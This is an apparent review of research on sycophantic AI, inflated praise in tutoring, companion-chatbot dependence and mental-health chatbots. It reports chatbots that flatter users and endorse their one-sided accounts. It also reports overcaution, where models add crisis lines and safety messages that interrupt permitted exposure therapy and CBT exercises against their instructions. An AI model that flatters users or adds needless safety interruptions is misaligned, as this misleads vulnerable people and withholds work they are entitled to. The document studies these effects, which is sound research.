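The chatbot's encouragement depended on whether students said they understood, not on whether they did. A student who was confident but wrong would still have read "Great!", so this was mild praise given regardless of quality, and it seems to have helped memory. But the comparison is weak because the neutral group read the same dull message 15 times, which may have made them less attentive. With about 31 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard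 deviations or more. Petrova's account mentions no test of persistence, and one session can't show what happens when students learn that the chatbot says "Great!" to everyone.

Survey evidence looks worse for flattering AI. Choudhary, Dastgeer and colleagues (2026), in *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, questioned 542 students at ten Saudi universities who used AI for coursework. Students rated how far their AI agreed with them even when they might be wrong, and whether it complimented their ideas regardless of quality. They also rated themselves on three other scales:

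| Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive laziness | Leaving the planning and checking of one's work to the AI, or avoiding hard tasks that it can do |
| AI dependence | Compulsive use, such as having tried and failed to cut down |
| Learner autonomy | Studying independently and with good habits |

The researchers proposed that flattery makes students lazier, that laziness turns into dependence, and that dependence reduces autonomy. They estimated each link in standard deviations. A student one standard deviation higher on perceived sycophancy was 0.380 higher on laziness, other things being equal. The equivalent figures were 0.452 from laziness to dependence and −0.304 from dependence to autonomy. The association through the whole chain is their product:

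0.380 × 0.452 × (−0.304) = −0.052

The total association between perceived sycophancy and autonomy was −0.354. The path through both laziness and dependence accounted for only about 15% of it, and about half was a direct association involving neither.

This survey shows only correlation. Choudhary and colleagues also tested the chain with dependence before laziness, and it was again statistically significant, though about half as strong. Reliance could also affect the ratings, since students who rely heavily on AI may notice its flattery more or ask questions that invite agreement. The researchers measured students' opinions of their AI but didn't examine its replies. Their scale also combines agreement and praise, so it can't isolate the effect of praise.

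One result in the survey doesn't fit the idea that flattery damages calibration. The students also predicted their scores on a ten-question quiz, then took it without AI. The gap between predicted and actual scores was almost unrelated to how sycophantic they thought their AI was (correlation no stronger than 0.06). The researchers used this to check their questionnaire, but it is also a null result for overconfidence, though a ten-question quiz measures calibration only roughly.

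### The missing trial

A trial could settle the matter by varying the praise while keeping the help the same, then testing students without the AI. The essay experiment proposed earlier, which would vary praise and help separately to study overconfidence, would need several additions to do this.

A test of persistence and performance without the AI would need problems that most students fail, because Mueller and Dweck found that praise for intelligence was harmful only after failure. Students could skip these problems, and the software would record how many minutes they spent before each skip. A group that received the same corrections without any praise would show whether accurate praise is better than none. The researchers would measure self-esteem at the start, since Brummelman and colleagues found that inflated praise had opposite effects on children with high and low self-esteem. They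 would also log requests for help during practice, to see whether praise makes students rely on the tutor more or less, and repeat the unaided test some weeks later.

Such a trial would need about 1,570 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in skips as small as the one in the corrected fractions experiment. Detecting a difference twice that size would take about 390 per group. Few schools have that many students, but a company with a popular tutor could recruit them from its own users and vary only the wording of the comments.

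## Testing whether companion users become dependent

To test whether users have become emotionally dependent on a companion, an assessor has to look at how they feel and behave when it is unavailable, and at whether it has replaced other people in their lives. A test of unaided performance can't detect this kind of dependence.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers have four main ways of measuring dependence, and each can mislead.

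| Measure | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence scale | Agreement with statements such as "I feel unsettled or distracted when I cannot use generative AI" | People who use AI mainly for work may agree too |
| Separation distress | Sadness when conversations end, or grief when a company changes the product | People are sad at the end of many things they enjoy |
| Return after a study | Use that continues when nobody pays for it | People also return to things that are merely fun or useful |
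| Displacement | Less time with other people, or less satisfaction with that time | Lonely people may have turned to the AI in the first place |

Many of the scales borrow from research on addiction. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, define three of the usual signs. Salience means an activity dominates a person's thinking and behaviour, tolerance means they need more of it to get the same effect, and withdrawal means they feel bad when they stop or suddenly cut down. A high score on such a scale is not a diagnosis, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official clinical diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. The share of users a study calls dependent therefore depends on the cutoff its researchers choose. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites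 a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed "light to moderate dependence", which could include many people with no problem.

Users can be attached to a companion without being dependent on it. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers of attachment: staying close to someone, feeling distress when separated, turning to them for comfort, and feeling secure enough to pursue one's own goals. Only separation distress is also a sign of emotional dependence, and the last marker would be a benefit. In one survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. The survey shows that Replika users were strongly attached to their companion, but it doesn't show that they would struggle to stop using it.

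Scales can also fail to identify people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, but their overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible. They also tended to disagree that they relied on chatbots too much.

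Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young people's experience of dependence. But the scales of emotional dependence may have been accurate for these 74 people, because only five reported using chatbots for anything like companionship. Most of the problems the participants described, such as handing over schoolwork or being unable to decide anything without asking the AI, are functional reliance. This distinction doesn't explain why they denied relying on chatbots too much, though perhaps some felt dependent without thinking it excessive. A company should ask about functional reliance and emotional dependence separately, since a single "AI dependence" score could hide either.

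In the same survey, people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but session length did not clearly differ. In usage logs, frequency may therefore be a better sign of dependence than session length. A product that warns users only after a long session could miss people who open it 20 times a day. Of 15 design features, only validation of the user's thoughts and feelings distinguished the groups. The dependent group said it somewhat increased their use, while the others reported almost no effect. Other features may matter too, because the researchers reported only differences larger than 0.7 standard deviations. People's accounts of why they use a product are also weak evidence of cause.

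### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

To find out whether a companion's behaviour makes people dependent, researchers have to vary that behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials, with 3,534 UK adults in total, in which researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user through behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and experiences, confiding in the user and showing a personal interest in them.

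They controlled the dose with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that represents a direction in a model's internal activity. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other cold and formal. Whenever the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, generated a reply, the software added a multiple of the vector to its activity partway through the calculation:

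steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaved normally. Positive values made it more relationship-seeking, and negative values made it avoid a relationship. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers steered the model this way instead of describing each manner in its instructions, which users can easily talk a model out of. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while models with a strong steering vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

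In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

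Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes and no longer enjoy them. The trial measured liking by having participants rate how engaging and likeable the AI was. It measured wanting mainly by their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

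The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
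| Relied on the AI | +2.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking versions' early advantage in engagement shrank by 62%. About half of this was because people tired of them, and their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest was because people came to like the colder versions more, and those ratings rose by 0.19. A company that compares two personalities in a single session will therefore overestimate how much more its users will enjoy the friendlier one a month later.

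Wanting did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points per week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Participants also felt less understood over time. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Dependence would make people feel worse at that point, but so could finishing a study they enjoyed, and 93% said they had enjoyed this one.

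The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, relationship-seeking versions of the AI did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones.

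Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5), while people found the most relationship-seeking version less appealing. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about λ = 0.28, so making such a model somewhat more relationship-seeking could increase attachment. Researchers who tested only an extreme personality might wrongly conclude that relationship-seeking puts people off.

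The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. The two groups differed partly because the reliance questions were about acting on the AI's advice, and people discussing government policy have less to act on. The AI's memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, even though people noticed it.

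To see how individuals changed, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month:

- 45.2% liked the AI more and wanted it more.
- 18.1% liked it less and wanted it less.
- 13.8% liked it more but did not want it more.
- 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency.

They estimate that one more person will show the pattern of liking less and wanting more for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who also discuss emotional topics, the figure is one for every 11. The pattern concerns only the direction of change, so these figures are not rates of addiction. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 10 out of 100 while their enjoyment fell slightly could be in this group.

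The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Compared with the colder versions, they changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but very small average benefits or harms. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking AI, but this advantage shrank over the month.

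The study compared friendlier versions with deliberately cold ones, so the effects look larger than a company should expect from a small change to an ordinary chatbot. The friendlier versions were also more sycophantic. In a separate test over a slightly wider range of doses, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from flattery and agreement rather than friendliness.

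### Three weeks of affirmation

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closer to isolating sycophancy. It reports five studies with 3,075 US adults who considered personal situations they wanted advice on. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two studies also included a challenging chatbot that questioned the user's reasoning.

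In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted from either a chatbot or someone close to them. They valued understanding and care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from people, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people then talked to a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic version rated it higher on understanding and care (d = 0.54) and on recognition (d = 0.73) than those given a neutral version, but no higher on practical advice. Sycophancy therefore provided more of the kinds of support that people mainly wanted from those close to them.

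A third group of 592 people talked to a chatbot and then imagined discussing the same matter with a particular friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, and the conversations with that person were only imagined.

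The longest of the studies lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support could do harm. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
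|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI for advice | Weaker (d = 0.19) | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower (d = 0.20) | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | d = −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | d = −0.08 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | d = 0.06 | No |
| Intellectual humility | d = 0.01 | No |

The sycophantic group still preferred to ask people for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared early and persisted, so the trial doesn't show that participants kept shifting toward AI. People can also be more willing to ask a chatbot for advice without needing it.

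The result on social satisfaction is closer to the concern about displacement. The sycophantic group saw other people as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less than the neutral group did, with average satisfaction of 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers think this is because people began comparing others with the chatbot. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers did not vary the gap itself, so it may not be the cause. They had also registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, which makes the result less reliable than one for a main outcome. The reported difference is between users of two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic group was less satisfied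 than people who used no AI.

The trial found no sign that three weeks of affirmation led people to see themselves more favorably compared with the average person. Rathje and colleagues did find this effect after brief sycophantic conversations about politics. Conversations about personal dilemmas may affect people differently from political ones, or the effect may not last.

The sycophancy trial and the trial by Kirk and colleagues also conflict on whether people come to feel more understood. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, this feeling declined over the month with every version. In the sycophancy trial, it rose slightly over three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it isn't clear which result would apply to a commercial companion.

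In the last study, 500 people talked with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The neutral chatbot may have been at a disadvantage because a second step removed any affirming language from its replies, which could make it sound colder than a normal product. Each conversation was also only three exchanges long. Even so, a company that lets users choose a personality can't assume that they will avoid the sycophantic one.

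### Time spent with ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT ran a trial in 2025 that measured emotional dependence directly. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises the results.

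Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot reported more loneliness, less contact with other people, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. All these associations were very small.

Participants chose how long to talk beyond five minutes, so lonelier people may simply have talked longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the changes over the month could have had other causes, such as the season. A better test would randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

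### Comparisons with word games and journaling

Guingrich and Graziano ran their own trial, which did include a group without AI. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

The word games were far more habit-forming than Replika, judging by a follow-up survey that 65 people from each group answered four weeks after the study ended. Of the word-game players, 62% had kept playing after the study, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. Most of the players who continued (26 people) were still playing when surveyed, compared with six people who were still using Replika.

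This is good evidence that most people who try Replika at a researcher's request don't become dependent on it. But regular use doesn't prove dependence, and the follow-up results don't show whether the six people still using Replika would have been distressed without it.

The trial also found no significant effects on loneliness, social health or relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed effects as small as those of the sycophantic chatbot. The Replika group did express a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. The temporary difference could mean that Replika made people more sociable or that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

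*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared talking to an AI friend with keeping a journal. On five evenings, 52 students at a Singapore university talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes, and on another five they wrote in a journal. About half started with the chatbot. After each week, the students completed an 11-item scale of dependence on generative AI.

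Students averaged 2.66 out of 5 on the dependence scale after chatting and 2.61 after journaling, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true difference could plausibly lie between −0.08 and +0.18 points, so the study makes a large immediate effect unlikely. However, Ho and colleagues did not measure dependence before the experiment, so they can't tell whether it rose or fell. If chatting raised dependence for more than a week, students who started with the chatbot would also have scored higher after journaling, hiding part of the effect. The scale also covered generative AI in general, and 25 minutes of friendly chat may hardly affect the answers of students who already use it for coursework.

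The students' self-esteem was slightly lower after chatting than after journaling (d = −0.29). This was one of ten exploratory outcomes. If the outcomes were unrelated to each other, at least one would reach significance by chance about 40% of the time.

Another experiment supports the distinction between attachment and dependence. As Guingrich and Graziano describe, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. After five weeks, the first group had become more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also said they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

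### Paid participants and committed users

The trials show that a friendlier or more affirming chatbot can slightly increase users' attachment and willingness to turn to AI, but not that a few weeks of use makes a typical adult dependent. None of them varied praise alone, so they can't show how much inflated praise contributes to these effects.

They also involved very little use. Participants in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues were supposed to talk to the AI for a total of 100 to 200 minutes over the month. Some of the 14 Replika users in an interview study that De Freitas describes used the app for hours in a day, so a committed user could exceed the trial's monthly total in one evening.

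Because participants were paid, the results are harder to apply to real users. Payment keeps people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned, so the average participant is less interested in it than the average customer. People who choose a companion may want a relationship from the start. They can also choose its personality, talk to it late at night and continue for years. The research chatbots also did not use the tactics some companion apps use to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

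Average results can also hide severe effects on a few people. Suppose a companion raises separation distress by 50 points out of 100 in 2% of users and has no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by only one point. A trial the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues could easily miss that rise, because its estimate of the difference in engagement, also on a 100-point scale, had a margin of error of about two points. Among a million users, 20,000 would be in serious difficulty. Assessors should therefore set a threshold for severe distress in advance and report how many people cross it, as well as the average.

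The trials offer little guidance on who these people are. Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 participants as vulnerable, for example because of loneliness or low self-esteem. They found no difference between this group and the other 47 in how much participants thought Replika had affected their social lives. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks. Neither trial set out to study people in acute distress, so these results don't rule out greater risks for them.

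Research on committed users finds much stronger reactions, but it can't show how common they are. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey's participants came from social media groups for companion chatbot users, which probably include few people who tried Replika and quickly lost interest.

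Product changes give researchers a natural test of separation distress. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, its users' Reddit posts became sadder and more often suggested poor mental health, according to a study that De Freitas co-wrote. They reacted more strongly than ChatGPT users did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In a survey from the same research, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. But *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review of such cases, concludes that the evidence shows an association between these disruptions and distress, not cause and effect. People may also grieve for something they valued but did not depend on.

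The wider literature has similar weaknesses. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) assessed 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it. Yan rated the evidence from six studies as moderate and from the other 16 as weaker.

Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in only 9.8% of messages from Replika and Character.AI users. Open-source LLMs could detect 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily. A company could therefore search its logs for users who repeatedly show several of these behaviours, rather than react to a single affectionate message.

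A trial among existing users would avoid the main problem with paid newcomers. Hwang and colleagues have already run an experiment with such users, asking 110 of them to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' views of the chatbot began to resemble their views of their own companions.

A company could invite its regular users to join a trial and randomly give half of the participants a less flattering version of their companion for three months. All participants would then take a planned break of a few days. If flattery contributes to emotional dependence, users of the less flattering version should find the break easier and have less trouble cutting down afterwards. The company would need to monitor participants closely and let anyone end the break early, because the people most likely to show an effect are also the most likely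 to find the break painful.

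## Judging encouragement in mental health support

People in distress need comfort, so a support chatbot can't avoid harm just by being less kind. Therapists accept a person's feeling as understandable, but may still question the interpretation or plan the person bases on it.

Suppose a man writes that his sister has cancelled dinner for the second time, that she obviously can't stand him, and that he will stop answering her messages. A chatbot could reply to each part in two ways:

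| What he writes | Reply that endorses everything | Reply that validates only the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| He is hurt | "It makes sense that you're hurt." | "It makes sense that you're hurt." |
| His sister can't stand him | "She clearly doesn't value you." | "Did she say why she cancelled?" |
| He will stop answering her | "Cutting her off takes real strength." | "What do you hope will happen if you stop answering?" |

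The two replies are equally kind about his hurt. The first states a guess about his sister's motives as fact, and its praise for his strength is inflated because nothing yet suggests that cutting her off is wise. The second allows that he may be right. If his sister had insulted him for years, agreeing that she had treated him badly could be accurate and helpful.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical literature in which good therapy depends on the therapist's willingness to challenge avoidance and one-sided accounts. The distinction between supporting someone and agreeing with them matters even more when the person has a delusion. Clinical guidance for psychosis, summarised in *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), recommends "non-collusive empathy", in which the clinician acknowledges the person's distress without agreeing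 with the belief behind it, and turns the conversation towards coping and safety. Psychiatrists question the belief only cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship.

### How comfort can keep a problem going

Reassurance can maintain anxiety. A woman who fears that her headache is a brain tumour feels better when someone tells her she will definitely be fine. But she has learned that asking makes the fear go away, not that she can tolerate the doubt, so she asks again when the next headache comes. A friend would eventually tire of reassuring her, but a chatbot will answer at any hour. Vecchione and colleagues cite a theoretical article by Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), which argues that general chatbots may reinforce reassurance-seeking and avoidance in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The article bases this argument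 on how these disorders work, not on measurements of chatbot users.

Long, sympathetic conversations about a problem can also worsen someone's mood. Psychologists call it co-rumination when friends repeatedly go over the same troubles together. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) draw on Amanda Rose's 2002 research on girls' and boys' friendships to point out that friends can be supportive and validating while they keep each other's attention on what is wrong and intensify the distress.

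Some of the chatbot users Vecchione and colleagues interviewed described something similar. One said the chatbot enabled her "overthinking and just dissecting every little situation" when she could have moved on faster. Another said its continual questions "really made me spiral worse" and that a later conversation with a therapist resolved the matter. Asking questions is therefore not enough to make a chatbot therapeutic, because a question can help someone test a belief but can also lead them to go over the same argument repeatedly.

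### A friend, a therapist and the same post

Chi and colleagues measured how a chatbot's role affects the support it gives. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people seeking advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend of the writer, and as the writer's licensed therapist. Two LLM judges then rated nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, which formed three groups:

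| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies with each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Calling feelings understandable, calming the user, affirming their worth | 80–93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction, gently questioning a moral judgement | 68–85% |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the user's account of motives or outcomes, agreeing about blame, intensifying the emotion | 19–40% |

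A reply endorses an interpretation when it presents the user's guess as fact, as in the rating guide's example, "They clearly don't respect you." The reply "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" does not endorse the interpretation, because it presents it as the user's own.

The next table shows how each role changed the replies, in standard deviations, compared with no role.

| Group | Friend | Therapist |
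|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

When told to act as a therapist, GPT-5.6 was more comforting than it was by default but endorsed users' views less, so comfort doesn't require agreement. When told to act as a friend, it endorsed users' claims about motives or outcomes 13 percentage points more often than it did as a therapist, and their judgements of blame 7 points more often. These differences are modest, but they came from a two-sentence instruction, and companies often present their chatbots as friends. GPT-5.6 also endorsed the views of people who were venting more than those of people seeking advice, by 0.31 standard deviations.

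Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme and 94 members of the public then judged a smaller set of replies. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behaviour, and a majority of the lay raters noticed only 18 of them. The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

The likely reason is that endorsement sounded like ordinary sympathy. The friend agreed with the user in a tone as calm and supportive as the therapist's. Lay raters guessed the chatbot's role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so they weren't simply inattentive.

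The result is less decisive than it seems. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and lay raters also missed a third of the reframing. The trained raters agreed much less about endorsement (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about soothing (0.80), which is understandable because a Reddit post gives only one side of a conflict. The study also didn't follow the people who wrote the posts, so it can't show whether endorsement harmed them. It does give companies good reason not to rely on helpfulness ratings, which hardly differed between roles that behaved differently.

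### Challenge and therapeutic method

A therapist also has to follow a method over a whole session. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) had 12 LLMs act as therapists for 50 simulated patients, and an LLM judge scored each conversation from 1 to 6. The models' averages ranged from 2.16 to 3.83. They did worse when patients had severe symptoms and when conversations were twice as long.

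Four psychologists read some of the conversations to check the judge, and their comments are more informative than the scores about how the AI challenged patients. One wrote that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone" and skipped deeper emotional work, which reinforced the patients' avoidance. Another comment was that the AI could create dependency, because it supplied all the solutions without first asking for the patient's ideas.

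The low scores reflect other faults besides a lack of challenge. The models did worst on a criterion that includes wordiness and unnatural language, and they wrote more than ten sentences per turn. The simulated patients also accepted suggestions too readily, so the models rarely faced resistance. Pombal and colleagues work at Sword Health, a digital health company. They tested models from 2025, so current models may do better.

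In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to provide better cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to test unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Before training, the model often resorted to general validation. Supervisors rate CBT therapists on 11 skills, each from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. The researchers had the model practise with simulated patients and rewarded it for higher scores on nine of these skills and for fewer safety failures.

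Two licensed practitioners then rated 20 conversations from each version without knowing which was which. The average skill score rose from 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6, and the average rate of safety failures, such as ignoring a crisis, fell from 38% to 20%. The model's score for interpersonal effectiveness also rose, from 2.3 to 4.0, so learning a method didn't make it colder.

The skill closest to challenging a patient is guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions that lead patients to examine their own conclusions. Huang and colleagues left it out of the reward because their two raters agreed too little about it. The trained model still improved on it in further tests with other simulated patients. But the evidence that training can teach a model when to challenge someone is weaker than the evidence that it can teach CBT in general, and neither shows that real patients would recover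 faster.

### When caution interferes with treatment

Caution can also make a chatbot clinically worse. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) studied prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress instead of escaping it. This teaches them that they can survive the feeling without being soothed. If the therapist interrupts to calm them, they may learn that they need soothing to get through it.

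In one study, four models replied to 250 moments from simulated therapy sessions. In one of these, a patient reliving a car crash describes shaking and being unable to move. The study's reference reply follows the treatment protocol by asking for a distress rating, which keeps the patient in the memory. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 told the patient that they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave a similar reply and added a crisis line. In another case, Gemini responded to the memory of a hostage situation as if it were happening and advised the patient to follow the authorities' instructions.

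Three LLM judges rated the replies from 0 to 1. In the largest group of cases, 175 moments of serious distress, all four models scored at least 0.90 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. Their scores for therapeutic appropriateness differed much more:

| Model | Therapeutic appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48 |

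An empathy score would have hidden these differences. A model can be warm without stopping the treatment. In the car crash example, Claude told the patient that the reaction made sense and said it was "right here with you", but didn't interrupt the memory.

In a second test, the models helped with 146 CBT exercises that challenged an unhelpful thought, and all of them did well. BN and colleagues then added a mention of self-harm or similar distress to 29 exercises. GPT-OSS completed 71% of the work in these, down from 92%. Claude usually finished the exercise, but in 31% of cases at least one judge noted that it had added a safety message. The researchers count this as interference because they had told the models to offer crisis resources only if danger was imminent. Checking on someone who mentions hurting themselves is a reasonable precaution for a chatbot used at home with no clinician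 present.

The researchers blame safety training, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without it. The pattern also differed between the two tests. Qwen and Gemini, which often interrupted exposure, were almost unaffected by the added distress in the CBT exercises, while Claude did best in the first test but did worse in the second. The judges were all LLMs, and they disagreed about what was appropriate. The strictest gave an average score of 0.52 and the most lenient 0.90, apparently because the lenient one judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation.

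The study's examples show that the same words can help in one setting and do harm in another. "You are safe" may steady someone panicking alone at home, but it interrupts a patient practising exposure with a therapist. A company that offers exposure treatment should therefore build it as a separate, supervised mode that gives the model a description of what the patient is doing, and test it with clinicians.

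### Whether patients get better

The best-known evidence of benefit is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot. Heinz and colleagues randomised 210 US adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot users than in the comparison group. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that the comparison group was on a waiting list.

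A waiting list controls for recovery that would have happened anyway, but it can't show why the treated group did better. Those people received a therapeutic method, a warm manner and regular attention all at once, and they probably expected to improve. Such benefits also may not last. A meta-analysis of 18 earlier trials with 3,477 people, which BN and colleagues cite, found that chatbots produced small short-term improvements in depression (0.26 standard deviations) and anxiety (0.19), but no substantial effect three months later.

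Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults who used a chatbot that Slingshot AI had trained for mental health. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, although 57% of participants were in a group that didn't respond to treatment. The study had no comparison group, and people often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved without the chatbot. Participants who felt a stronger working relationship with it early on had better outcomes. Its warmth may have helped them, but people who are already recovering may feel more positive about the chatbot.

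To tell whether a therapeutic chatbot's method helps people, or just the attention it gives them, researchers need to compare it with something else that engages them. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with 45 university students, compared a chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for managing emotions, with a general chatbot and a web page. Students who used the therapeutic chatbot came to use more positive language than those who used the general one (d = 0.99). Participants kept to the programme in 71% of weeks with the therapeutic chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot.

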